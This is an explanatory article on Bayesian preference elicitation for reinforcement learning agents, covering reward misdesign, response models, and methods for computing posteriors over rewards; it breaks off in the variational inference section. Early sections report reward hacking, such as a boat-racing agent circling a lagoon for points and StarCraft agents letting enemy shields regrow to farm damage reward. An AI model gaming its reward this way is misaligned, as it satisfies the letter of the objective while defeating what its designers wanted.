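# Bayesian preference elicitation for reinforcement learning agents

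## An agent that is unsure what its user wants

Bayesian preference elicitation is a way for a machine, called an agent, to find out what a person wants before or while acting on that person's behalf. The agent keeps a probability distribution over the goals the person might have, asks the person questions, updates the distribution after each answer, and uses it to choose its behaviour. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can, the agent uses the answers to infer the reward function, which is the rule that scores what it does.

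The idea comes from decision analysis. In *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000) wanted to advise pregnant women about prenatal tests. They treated each patient's utility function, which scores how good or bad each outcome would be for her, as a random variable that they could narrow down by asking her questions. *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis, 2011) later restated the problem of inferring rewards from observed behaviour in the same terms.

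### Why rewards are hard to write

Most treatments of reinforcement learning take the reward function as given, but in practice somebody has to write it. According to Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, the field's standard textbook spends four paragraphs on how to do this. Someone writing a reward function for driving has to list everything that matters about a trip (progress, collisions, the law, fuel, the passenger's comfort, the people outside the car), choose a measurement for each item, and combine the measurements into one number.

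Knox and colleagues checked how well published research had managed this by comparing two imagined trips. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination; in the other, it never leaves its parking space. Nine of the reward functions they studied closely allowed the comparison, and seven of those gave the crash the higher score. They also calculated how often a car could crash before each function scored driving below staying parked. Even under the strictest function, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old and still score higher than a parked car. One of the nine functions came from work on a racing video game, where road standards hardly apply. The eight research teams that told Knox and colleagues how they chose their numbers had all adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car learned to drive acceptably.

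A flaw of this kind matters because the agent optimises the formula as written. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) collects first-hand cases. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, researchers used the game's score as the reward, assuming that a high score meant a good race. Their agent found a lagoon where it could circle forever, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and never finished the course, but it scored on average 20 percent more than human players. In a StarCraft II benchmark, the reward counted damage to enemy shields. Some enemy units' shields grow back, so the agents let their opponents recover and then hit them again.

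Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, tested two ways of using a language model to turn a very detailed description of the true reward into a reward function. In the first, Google's Gemini 3 wrote the reward as code. In the second, a language model read the same description and answered questions of the form "which of these two outcomes is better?", and the researchers fitted a reward to the answers. They measured how closely each reward ranked behaviour in the true order (1 means the same order, 0 no relation). On a simulated task of giving insulin to a diabetes patient, with a true reward that puts health risks first, the coded reward scored 0.21 and the fitted reward scored 0.84.

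The comparisons don't always have the advantage. Where the true reward was the average speed of traffic, direct writing scored 1.00 and the comparisons 0.97. On a second, more complicated traffic reward, both did badly, at 0.17 and 0.20. Also, no human answered these questions. Still, the pattern fits what others find when language models write rewards. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) counted the failures of two such methods, Eureka and URDP, on 20 robot manipulation tasks. 21.2 percent of Eureka's rewards and 12.6 percent of URDP's gave the robot nothing useful to learn from, and a further 10.4 and 4.7 percent let it score highly while failing the task.

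A designer writes a reward that produces the right behaviour in the situations they have in mind, but the agent may then meet one they didn't consider, such as a new kind of terrain. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) argues that the written reward is only an observation about what the designer wants, and that the agent should interpret it in the context in which the designer wrote it. If that's right, the agent needs some way to consider several candidate rewards at once.

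### States, rewards and weights

Suppose a robot has to carry a full cup of coffee across a desk with an open laptop on it. The state is the situation at one moment, here the position of the arm, the tilt of the cup and the position of the laptop. An action is the next movement. A policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, or gives each action a probability. When the robot follows its policy from start to finish, it produces a trajectory, the full sequence of states and actions.

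The reward function gives each step a number, and the agent tries to maximize the sum of these numbers over the trajectory. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) includes a discount factor between 0 and 1 in the sum, which makes later rewards count for less. The cup example leaves out the discount factor.

A reward function could in principle be any rule at all, which is too many possibilities to ask about. So researchers usually assume that a few measurable aspects of behaviour, called features, carry everything the user cares about, and that the reward is their weighted sum:

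R(ξ) = w₁φ₁(ξ) + w₂φ₂(ξ) + … + wₖφₖ(ξ)

Here ξ is a trajectory, each φ is a feature summed along it, and each w is a reward weight, which measures how much the user cares about that feature. The agent can compute the features but doesn't know the weights. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses this form for a simulated robot arm that carries coffee past a laptop and a person. The features are the distance to the laptop, the distance to the person, the height above the table and how upright the cup stays. The scene also includes an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker, whose true weights are zero, because a real agent won't know in advance which objects are irrelevant.

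The weighted sum can't represent every user's preferences. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) tested a simulated user whose preferences didn't fit one. The linear model stopped improving while it still got more than 10 percent of comparisons wrong, but a more flexible model kept learning. Two features are still enough to explain the method.

Say the robot can take a wide route around the laptop or a close route past it. The wide route gives one extra unit of clearance and costs one extra unit of time. The robot considers just two hypotheses about its user, "careful" and "fast":

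| Hypothesis | Weight on clearance | Weight on time | Wide route's reward minus close route's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 3 | −1 | 3 − 1 = 2 |
| Fast | 1 | −2 | 1 − 2 = −1 |

A careful user would gain 2 from the wide route and a fast user would lose 1, though even the fast user puts some value on keeping coffee away from the laptop.

### One question, one update

Before asking any questions, the robot has no reason to favour either hypothesis, so its starting distribution, called the prior, gives each a probability of 50 percent. In a real application, the prior can be more informative. Chajewska and colleagues proposed estimating it from databases of other patients' utilities, which many medical centres already collected.

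The robot now shows the user both routes and asks which is better. To learn from the answer, it needs a response model, which is an assumption about how likely each answer is from each kind of user. In *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, Boutilier (2002) writes this model as Pr(r | q, u), the probability of response r to question q from a user whose true utility function is u. This definition allows for mistakes, since a careful user may misjudge the distance or click the wrong picture.

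A common choice for comparisons is the Boltzmann model, which for two options takes the same form as what statisticians call the Bradley-Terry model. It makes the better option more likely, and the more so the bigger the gap in reward:

P(user picks wide) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × gap))

The last column of the table shows the gap. The rationality coefficient β measures how reliably the user picks the better option. At β = 0, the user answers at random and the robot can learn nothing. At β = 1, a careful user picks the wide route with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−2)) = 0.881, and a fast user picks it with probability 1 / (1 + exp(1)) = 0.269.

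The user picks the wide route. To update its beliefs by Bayes' rule, the agent multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by the probability of that answer under the hypothesis, then divides each product by the sum of the products so that the results add up to 1.

P(careful | wide) = (0.5 × 0.881) / (0.5 × 0.881 + 0.5 × 0.269) = 0.766

This new distribution, 76.6 percent careful and 23.4 percent fast, is the posterior, and it becomes the prior for the next question. If the user had picked the close route, the same arithmetic would have lowered the probability of "careful" to 14.0 percent, a larger change than the increase from picking the wide route. The close route is more informative because a careful user would pick it only about 12 times in 100, whereas a fast user picks the wide route more than a quarter of the time.

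### The loop

The full procedure repeats this update inside a cycle of four steps.

1. Believe: hold a probability distribution over reward functions, starting from the prior.
2. Ask: choose a query, that is, a question for the user, and put it to them.
3. Update: apply Bayes' rule to the answer, using the response model.
4. Act: choose behaviour using the posterior, or go back and ask again.

*APReL* (2021), a software library for robot learning, follows the cycle closely. It builds its first distribution over the weights from the user's demonstrations, refines it with comparisons or rankings that the program selects, and produces a posterior that can be used to optimise the robot's behaviour. Selecting queries this way is less convenient. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) points out that the queries have to come one after another, because each choice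 depends on all the earlier answers.

An agent can also ask questions while it acts. In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (2023), the robot acts on its current posterior and consults an expert only when the expected benefit of an answer passes a threshold. Asking so selectively makes sense because the agent rarely needs a complete picture of the user's wishes. As Boutilier explains, a good decision usually requires only part of the utility function. If there is no laptop on the desk today, the robot doesn't yet need to know how the user feels about laptops.

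### Asking, watching and fitting

Two better-known techniques also learn rewards from people, and it's easy to confuse them with elicitation.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward from a person's existing behaviour. The learner watches a person carry cups and works out what weights would make those movements sensible. The method can be fully Bayesian. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis start from a prior over reward functions and end with a posterior, as in the cup example, but they say that they don't deal with active elicitation, so their learner has to use whatever behaviour it gets. If the person only ever carries cups across an empty desk, a careful user and a fast one will both go straight across, and the learner couldn't tell them apart even from a thousand recordings. An agent that can ask questions could tell them apart by showing the user a picture of a desk with a laptop on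 it.

Kaufmann and colleagues list further problems with demonstrations: good ones aren't always available, people often don't demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine, and the learner struggles to do better than its teacher. But Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis found that policies based on their inferred rewards did outperform the demonstrator by the demonstrator's own standards, though they assume the demonstrator already acts nearly optimally.

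An agent that chooses its questions also saves the user's time. In a simulation reported in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, a learner that asked random comparisons needed about 958 before it predicted preferences with 10 percent error. Choosing each question for its expected information cut that to 563, and another selection rule, called Boundary Lookahead, cut it to 413. Users wouldn't want to answer that many questions about an everyday task, but the simulated task was deliberately demanding.

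The other related method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is used in much of the training of today's chatbots. People do answer comparisons in RLHF, and the response model is typically the same Bradley-Terry formula. But standard RLHF keeps only the single reward model that makes the recorded answers most probable, which it finds by maximum likelihood. It then trains the agent to score highly on that model.

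In the cup example, maximum likelihood compares 0.881 with 0.269 and picks "careful". This discards the 23.4 percent chance that the user is in a hurry, leaving the agent no basis for caution or for deciding what to ask next. *RewardUQ* (2026) similarly criticizes reward models for language because they give each text one score and neglect the uncertainty that comes from having seen only finitely many comparisons. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) also starts from the fact that the standard pipeline uses one fixed number where it could use a distribution.

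RLHF and preference elicitation overlap in practice. The original version of RLHF trained several reward models side by side and picked the comparisons on which they disagreed most, using disagreement as a crude measure of uncertainty. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) note that the inventors of this method reported that it made performance worse on some tasks. Cercola et al. instead fit the usual single reward model first, then estimate a distribution around the fitted values and use it to choose the next comparison.

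## How an answer becomes evidence

When the user in the cup example chose the wide route, the robot's belief that the user was "careful" rose from 50 to 76.6 percent. The choice affected this calculation only through the probability that a careful user would make it (0.881) and the probability that a fast user would (0.269). With different probabilities, the same choice could have raised the belief by a different amount or lowered it.

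The numbers come from the response model, Pr(r | q, R). For any query q and true reward R, the probabilities of all the possible answers r add up to 1. With two hypotheses, Bayes' rule takes a short form:

odds after = odds before × Pr(r | q, R₁) / Pr(r | q, R₂)

In the example, a careful user would make this click with probability 0.881 and a fast one with probability 0.269. The ratio is 3.28, so even odds become 3.28 to 1, or a 76.6 percent probability that the user is careful. If the robot's model assumed that this user always clicks the picture on the left, the ratio would be 1 and the belief wouldn't change. If it assumed instead that the user had misread the question as "which route is worse?", the click would have probability 0.119 for a careful user and 0.731 for a fast one, and the probability of "careful" would fall to 14.0 percent.

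Because only the ratio matters, the agent can ignore any factor that is the same under every hypothesis. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this for recorded behaviour. The chance that an action leads from one state to the next doesn't depend on what the person wants, so it cancels.

*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) builds a learning system on this separation. It uses the same representation of the reward for every kind of feedback and puts everything specific to one kind in that kind's response model. To add a new kind of feedback, a researcher only has to specify how probable each answer would be.

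### Choosing between options

Boutilier works with a kind of question called the standard gamble. The best possible outcome has utility 1 and the worst has utility 0. The agent asks whether the user would prefer some middling outcome for certain to a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability l and the worst otherwise. The gamble's expected utility is l, so a user who never made mistakes would say yes whenever the middling outcome's utility u is at least l. Boutilier allows for mistakes with two fixed error rates:

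Pr(yes | u ≥ l) = 1 − p_fn

Pr(yes | u < l) = p_fp

Here p_fn is the rate of false negatives and p_fp the rate of false positives. Say the best outcome is hot coffee and a dry laptop, the worst is coffee in the laptop, and the middling one is lukewarm coffee that arrives late. A careful user gives late coffee a utility of 0.9 and a fast user gives it 0.6. The robot asks with l = 0.8, assuming p_fn = 0.2 and p_fp = 0.1. A yes then has probability 0.8 from a careful user and 0.1 from a fast one, and it raises the belief in "careful" to 88.9 percent. (In a formula later in the paper, Boutilier attaches the two rates to the wrong sides of the threshold, so anyone implementing the method should start from these definitions.)

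Fixed error rates treat close calls and obvious ones alike. A user with a utility of 0.79 would wrongly say yes exactly as often as a user with a utility of 0.1. In the Boltzmann model, mistakes become rarer as the gap grows. Written with both rewards instead of their gap, the formula for a comparison is:

P(ξ₁ preferred to ξ₂) = exp(β R(ξ₁)) / (exp(β R(ξ₁)) + exp(β R(ξ₂)))

For more than two options, the denominator gets one term for each.

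Kaufmann and colleagues give one derivation of this exponential formula. They assume that the user perceives each option's utility with some random error and picks whichever option looks best at that moment. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side, the choice probabilities match the formula exactly.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive the Boltzmann distribution another way. If all we know about a person is that their choices fall short of the best available reward by ε on average, many probability distributions fit. The one with the highest entropy, and so the one that adds no further information, is the Boltzmann distribution. Each ε corresponds to one value of β, and a smaller ε means a larger β. A negative β describes someone who tends to pick the worse option. At β = 1, the careful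 user picks the close route 11.9 percent of the time and loses 2 units when they do, so ε is 0.24.

Neither derivation is evidence that people choose this way. Modellers pick the Gumbel distribution partly because it gives a convenient formula, and the entropy argument is only a way to choose assumptions when they know very little.

Sometimes the user can't tell the options apart. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, imagine a robot asking whether it should reach for a plate at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. They add a third answer, "about equal", and a number δ for the smallest difference the user notices:

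P(ξ₁) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + R(ξ₂) − R(ξ₁)))

P(about equal) = (exp(2δ) − 1) × P(ξ₁) × P(ξ₂)

P(ξ₂) is the first formula with the two trajectories swapped, and β is 1. At δ = 0 the third answer has probability zero and the ordinary comparison returns. With δ = 1, the value Bıyık and colleagues used in simulation, the cup example looks like this:

| Answer | Probability if careful | Probability if fast | Belief in "careful" afterwards |
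|---|---|---|---|
| Wide route | 0.731 | 0.119 | 86.0% |
| About equal | 0.222 | 0.381 | 36.8% |
| Close route | 0.047 | 0.500 | 8.7% |

An answer of "about equal" is evidence that the user is fast, because the two routes differ by only 1 unit for a fast user and by 2 for a careful one. Picking the wide route is also stronger evidence than before (86.0 percent instead of 76.6), because an unsure user could have answered "about equal". In simulations by Bıyık and colleagues, adding this third answer consistently reduced the number of wrong answers. Their study with real people offered only the two trajectories, so it doesn't show whether people use the third answer the way the formula assumes.

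### Showing and correcting

A demonstration is a stretch of behaviour that the user performs, such as carrying the cup across the desk. The usual model treats it as a series of choices, one at each step. What the user compares at each step is the action value Q*(s, a), the total reward to expect from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. The probability of the demonstration is a product over its steps:

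P(demonstration | R) = ∏ exp(β Q*(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q*(s, b))

The sum runs over every action b that the user could have taken in that state. Using Q* instead of the immediate reward matters because a person may accept a lower reward now for a higher one later. For example, the wide route takes extra time, and its benefit appears only when the arm reaches the laptop.

*Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists two alternative response models. The maximum entropy model makes the probability of a whole trajectory proportional to the exponential of its total reward. The other assumes that the person acts perfectly apart from occasional slips. The choice of response model can change what the agent concludes.

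Suppose three equally good trajectories swing wide of the laptop and one passes close to it, and the user demonstrates one of the wide ones. Under the step-by-step model, the user first decides whether to go wide, with the same probabilities as before, and then picks one of the three wide trajectories at random. The probabilities for that second choice are the same for both kinds of user, so they cancel, and the belief in "careful" again ends at 76.6 percent. Under the maximum entropy model, the user picks among all four complete trajectories. Even a fast user then goes wide 52.5 percent of the time, because more of the trajectories are wide, and the same demonstration leaves the belief at 64.6 percent.

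A correction starts from something the robot did. The robot follows a trajectory ξ_R, the user changes part of it, and the agent treats the result as a comparison between the two versions:

P(correction | R) = exp(β R(ξ_corr)) / (exp(β R(ξ_corr)) + exp(β R(ξ_R)))

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls this a localized comparison, because the two trajectories differ only around the change. Suppose the robot starts on the close route and the user nudges its arm outwards, which adds half a unit of clearance and 0.2 units of time. A careful user gains 1.3 from the nudge and a fast user gains 0.1. At β = 1, the belief in "careful" rises only to 60.0 percent, because the nudge adds so little time that even a fast user has a slight reason to make it.

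The formula requires both the robot's original trajectory and the user's corrected one. The agent has the original on record if the user waits until the robot has finished, but if the user takes over halfway, the agent has to estimate what the robot would have done next, as Kaufmann and colleagues point out.

### Ratings and stops

With a rating, the user gives one trajectory a score from a short scale. Baur and colleagues use the ordered logit model, which statisticians developed for survey answers. The user forms a noisy impression of the trajectory's reward, and a row of cutpoints ψ divides the possible impressions into categories. The probability of category k is the probability that the impression falls between two neighbouring cutpoints:

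P(rating = k | R) = F(ψ_k − R(ξ)) − F(ψ_{k−1} − R(ξ))

where F(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), and the outermost cutpoints lie at minus and plus infinity.

The robot drives the wide route and asks the user to rate it "bad", "fine" or "good". Relative to the close route, the wide route is worth 2 to a careful user and −1 to a fast one. If the cutpoints between ratings are −0.5 and 1.5, a careful user answers "good" with probability 0.622 and a fast user with probability 0.076, so "good" raises the robot's belief that the user is careful to 89.1 percent. Both users answer "fine" with probability 0.302, so the robot learns nothing from that answer. A more generous user might have cutpoints at −2.5 and −0.5, in which case "good" raises the belief only to 71.0 percent.

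A simpler method treats the score itself as a measurement of the reward. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) fit their reward model to ratings from 1 to 10 by minimising the squared difference between the predicted reward and the rating. This assumes that the step from 4 to 5 is as large as the step from 9 to 10. With cutpoints, the agent can fit the spacing between ratings along with the reward, but it has more numbers to learn.

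The user can also press a stop button. Jeon and colleagues treat this as a choice between two trajectories. In one, the robot carries on as planned; in the other, it does what it has done so far and then stays where it is until the time runs out:

P(stop | R) = exp(β R(ξ_halted)) / (exp(β R(ξ_halted)) + exp(β R(ξ_R)))

Suppose the robot is about to take the close route, and stopping it would preserve one unit of clearance but add two units of time. A careful user gains 1 by stopping it, while a fast user loses 3. If the user presses the button once, the belief that they are careful rises to 93.9 percent.

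Baur and colleagues model the moment of the stop instead. At each step, they measure how much worse the robot's action was than the best one available, which they write Δ. The chance that the user stops the robot at step τ, given that they haven't already, depends on the mistakes so far:

h(τ) = 1 − exp(−λ Σ ρ^(τ−t) Δ_t)

The sum runs over steps t from 1 to τ. A larger λ means a less patient user, and ρ, which is at most 1, sets how quickly the user forgets old mistakes. Statisticians call h a hazard. The probability of a stop at step τ is h(τ) times the probability of no stop at any earlier step.

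Suppose the close route takes four steps, and for a careful user each one is 0.5 worse than the best step. For a fast user the close route is the best one, so Δ is always zero. With λ = 0.5 and ρ = 1, a careful user stops the robot at the third step with probability 0.249 and lets it finish with probability 0.082. A fast user always lets it finish. So if the robot gets past the laptop without being stopped, the probability it assigns to the user being careful falls from 50 to 7.6 percent.

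The hazard model gives zero probability to a stop before the robot has made any mistake. If the user sees that the arm is about to swing towards the laptop and hits the button in time, the agent would have to conclude that the earlier movements were wrong. Treating the stop as a choice between halting and continuing handles this case better, because it compares what would happen next under each option. But it describes a single decision, so it doesn't explain why a user might tolerate one bad step and lose patience at the third.

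### Every answer as a choice

Most of these formulas have the same shape, with the exponentiated reward of what the user did on top and a sum over what they could have done underneath. Jeon and colleagues turned that shape into a general recipe, which they call reward-rational choice. The researcher supplies two things for each feedback type:

- The option set C, which contains everything the user could have done.
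- The mapping ψ from each option to a trajectory, or to a probability distribution over trajectories. Jeon and colleagues call it the grounding function.

The mapping is necessary because the reward function only scores trajectories. It has no value for a sentence or a press of a button. With both parts in place, the response model is:

P(c | R, C) = exp(β E[R(ψ(c))]) / Σ_c′ exp(β E[R(ψ(c′))])

E stands for the average over the distribution, when there is one. The table shows the filled-in recipe for various feedback types.

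| Feedback | Options | What each option maps to |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories on the screen | Itself |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the user could have shown | Itself |
| Physical push | Every push the user could have made | The robot's trajectory, smoothly bent to fit the push |
| Improved trajectory | The robot's version and the user's version | Itself |
| Stop | Press the button or do nothing | Staying still from then on, or the original plan |
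| Reward or punishment | +1 or −1 | What the robot did, or what the user had expected |
| Instruction | All the instructions the user might have given | All trajectories consistent with the instruction, with equal probability |
| Hand-written reward | All the rewards the designer might have written | How the robot behaves in training with that reward |
| State of the room | All the states the room could be in | All past human behaviour that would have led to that state |

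In a comparison, the user sees both options, so they are explicit. In most of the other rows, the options are implicit, and the researcher has to guess what the user was choosing from. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can make the inference worse.

The evidence from a nudge to the robot's arm depends on what else the user could have done. When the only options were to nudge the arm or leave it alone, the nudge was mild evidence for "careful", at 60.0 percent. Suppose the user could also push the arm all the way out to the wide route, which is worth 2 to a careful user and −1 to a fast one. The small nudge then has probability 0.304 from a careful user and 0.447 from a fast one, and the belief in "careful" falls to 40.5 percent, because a careful user would probably have pushed harder.

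People reason about language in much the same way. As Jeon and colleagues note, a robot that never moves has obeyed the instruction "Do not go into the water". But a person who wanted the robot to stay still would have said so, and an agent can infer this by considering the other instructions the person could have given. The row for reward and punishment relies on the finding that people tend to praise or punish a robot for doing better or worse than they expected. Reading "+1" as a fixed amount of reward would therefore misinterpret them.

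As β grows, the model approaches a hard rule that the user always picks the best option. Under that rule, each answer implies only that the chosen trajectory's reward is at least as high as each alternative's. With linear rewards, Larian and colleagues write this as w · (Φ⁺ − Φ⁻) ≥ 0, where w is the list of weights and Φ⁺ and Φ⁻ are the features of the preferred trajectory and the other one. In the cup example, picking the wide route means the two weights must add up to at least zero. "Careful" satisfies this, since 3 − 1 = 2, but "fast" is ruled out, since 1 − 2 = −1.

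The recipe doesn't cover every kind of answer, as Jeon and colleagues acknowledge. Demonstrations scored by action values need a variant in which options map to actions. The standard gamble fits, since a gamble is a distribution over outcomes, but Boutilier's fixed error rates don't. Ratings with cutpoints and the hazard model for stops use different formulas. Bayes' rule still works with all of them because it needs only a probability for each answer.

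Sometimes researchers have to decide for themselves what an answer means. In *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds*, Chen, Truong and colleagues (2025) worked on brachytherapy, a cancer treatment that places a radiation source inside the body. Their system shows a clinician several treatment plans, and the clinician responds by moving a limit, such as the highest acceptable dose to the bladder.

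Chen and colleagues read the clinician's adjustment of the limit as a ranking, in which plans closer to the new limit come first. They used the Plackett-Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of Boltzmann choices in which the clinician picks a favourite from all the plans, then a favourite from the rest, and so on. They support this reading with psychological research on how reference points change people's judgements. Still, the clinician never ranked anything, and a different reading of the same adjustment would have produced a different posterior.

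### Five premises

These formulas rely on assumptions about the user that researchers often leave unstated. Lindner and El-Assady (2022, *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*) think researchers use such simple models mainly because they make learning tractable. Each of the five assumptions below makes some part of the calculation possible.

1. **The user has a fixed true reward.** The weights are the same at the last question as at the first. This lets the agent pool all its evidence, because an answer from the start of the session still counts in full at the end. Without it, the agent would also need a model of how preferences change.

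2. **The true reward is among the candidates.** In the cup example, the user really is either "careful" or "fast". This means that enough well-chosen questions can lead the agent to the truth. Bayes' rule only redistributes probability among the hypotheses the agent started with, so a reward with a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the user says.

3. **Answers depend on the reward alone.** Once we fix the question and the reward, all that remains is random error. It makes no difference which picture is on the left, how tired the user is, or what they hope the robot will do with the answer. The agent can then read every answer as evidence about the reward, without modelling anything else about the person. Lindner and El-Assady describe the usual assumption as noisy but unbiased feedback.

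4. **Answers are independent given the reward.** Once we know what the user wants, one answer tells us nothing more about the next. The agent can therefore multiply the probabilities of the answers, in any order and even across feedback types. If the user picks the wide route in three separate comparisons like the first, the probabilities are 0.881³ = 0.683 for "careful" and 0.269³ = 0.019 for "fast", and the belief in "careful" reaches 97.2 percent. If the user were only repeating the first answer for the sake of consistency, the belief should have stayed at 76.6 percent.

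5. **The agent knows β.** This tells it how far to move on each answer. One pick of the wide route raises the belief in "careful" to 65.9 percent at β = 0.5, 76.6 percent at β = 1 and 89.2 percent at β = 2. It also fixes the scale of the reward. The formula contains only the product of β and R, so a user with weights twice as large and a β half as large would give exactly the same answers with the same probabilities. Bıyık and colleagues describe how an agent could learn β and δ along with the weights. Other feedback types have their own versions of β, such as the cutpoints for ratings and λ and ρ for stops, and the agent has to know or learn those too.

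## Computing the belief over rewards

With two hypotheses, the robot's posterior took only a few lines of arithmetic. But a real user might put a weight of 2.4 on clearance and −1.7 on time, which is neither "careful" nor "fast". Once the weights can take any value, the sum in Bayes' rule becomes an integral over every possible reward function:

p(R | D) = p(D | R) p(R) / ∫ p(D | R′) p(R′) dR′

D stands for all the answers so far. The numerator is easy to compute for any single R. The integral in the denominator has an exact formula only for certain pairs of prior and response model, and *Preference Construction* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains that the Bradley-Terry model doesn't form such a pair with the prior used there. With one or two weights, a computer can instead approximate the integral by adding up values on a fine grid. At a hundred values per weight, the grid has 10,000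 points for two weights but 10²⁰ for ten.

A version of the cup example with only one unknown number is small enough to compute on a grid, so it can be used to check the approximate methods. Let g be the wide route's reward minus the close route's, which was 2 for the careful user and −1 for the fast one. The robot's prior for g is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The user picks the wide route, and β is 1. On a fine grid, the posterior has mean 1.21 and standard deviation 1.59, and the probability that the wide route is better (g > 0) is 77.8 percent.

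### Why demonstrations cost the most

The robot computes the features of the two trajectories in a comparison once, and then needs only a weighted sum of them to test each candidate reward. A demonstration takes more computation because its response model uses the action values Q*, which assume the best possible behaviour after each action. That behaviour depends on the reward, so the robot has to solve the whole planning problem again for each candidate.

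Computing Q* takes a fraction of a second on a small map. In larger problems the agent has to train a neural network to estimate it, which can take hours. Chan and van der Schaar (2021) point out in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a sampling method would have to repeat this training thousands of times.

### Sampling one reward at a time

Metropolis-Hastings sampling avoids the integral by collecting a long list of reward functions in which each one appears about as often as its posterior probability warrants. It belongs to a family called Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), in which each sample depends on the one before. In its simplest form, it works like this:

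1. Start from any reward function.
2. Propose a random change to it.
3. Multiply prior by likelihood for the new reward and for the old one, and divide the new product by the old.
4. If the ratio is at least 1, move to the new reward. Otherwise, move with probability equal to the ratio.
5. Add the current reward to the list, even if it's the same as last time, and go back to step 2.

Suppose the chain is at g = 2 and the proposed value is g = −0.5. The height of the prior is proportional to exp(−g²/8), which is 0.607 for the old value and 0.969 for the new one. The probability of the user's answer is 0.881 under the old value and 0.378 under the new one. The products are 0.534 and 0.366, so the ratio of new to old is 0.685. The computer draws a random number between 0 and 1 and gets 0.81. That's above 0.685, so the chain stays at 2, and 2 is added to the list again. After enough steps, about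 77.8 percent of the values on the list will be above zero.

The integral doesn't have to be computed because it would divide both products and cancel in their ratio. The method also doesn't assume any particular shape for the posterior, but it takes time to run.

Ramachandran and Amir introduced Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning in 2007 with a sampler that takes random steps on a grid of reward functions and solves the planning problem at each step. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis instead drew each proposal independently from the prior, so the prior cancels and the acceptance ratio depends only on the likelihoods. They also sampled β, which represents how reliable the demonstrator is, along with the reward, so their learner doesn't have to know it in advance. They collected 10,000 samples per run and discarded the first 2,000, which still depended on the starting point. When they ran the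 2007 method on the same problems, it improved only slightly on the reward it started from. They attributed this to its restrictive prior.

A Markov chain Monte Carlo sampler can draw its proposals from the prior when there is little data. With a lot of data, nearly every proposal would fit badly and the chain would hardly move. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains that the chain accepts most small random steps, but consecutive samples are then so alike that they add little information. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo uses the gradient of the posterior to propose distant rewards that are still probable, but the gradient is hard to compute when finding a reward's likelihood requires solving a planning problem.

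The same paper gets around this by proposing Q-values and computing the reward from them:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × (average over next states s′ of the best Q(s′, a′))

where γ is the discount factor. This direction takes one line of arithmetic, while the other takes a full planning run. The prior then scores the reward and the response model scores the Q-values. The resulting sampler, ValueWalk, coped with larger problems than the 2007 method, but it remains slow when there are many unknowns. The researchers behind *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used it to choose which demonstrations to request, and they had to restart the chain after every new one.

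### Gaussian summaries

The Laplace approximation is faster. It uses an optimiser to find the most probable reward, where prior times likelihood peaks, and fits a bell curve around it. The curve's variance is one divided by the curvature of the logarithm of prior times likelihood at the peak. In the example, the peak is at g = 1.04 and the curvature is 0.443, so the standard deviation is 1.50. The approximation gives a 75.6 percent probability that the wide route is better, while the true probability is 77.8 percent.

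The error arises because the true posterior is lopsided. Picking the wide route is strong evidence against a very negative g but little evidence against a very positive one, and a symmetrical curve can't represent that. The approximation loses more when the posterior has two peaks. If the answers fit either a very careful user or a very hurried one, the optimiser finds one peak and the approximation leaves out the other.

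For several weights, the curvature becomes a matrix. *RewardUQ* gives it for comparisons:

H = Σ p(1 − p) (Φ⁺ − Φ⁻)(Φ⁺ − Φ⁻)ᵀ + λI

The sum runs over the comparisons, p is the predicted probability of the answer, and λ is the strength of the prior. The factor p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5, so comparisons with the least predictable answers narrow the belief most. The standard deviation of the reward of an option with features φ is √(φᵀ H⁻¹ φ), which is large for options that differ from everything the user has compared so far.

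### Variational inference and AVRIL

Variational inference also settles for a simple distribution, but it adjusts the whole curve instead of measuring one point. The researcher picks a family of distributions, q, and an optimiser looks for the member closest to the posterior. Measuring the distance directly would require the integral again, so the optimiser maximises an equivalent quantity, the evidence lower bound:

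E_q[log p(D | R)] − KL(q(R) ‖ p(R))

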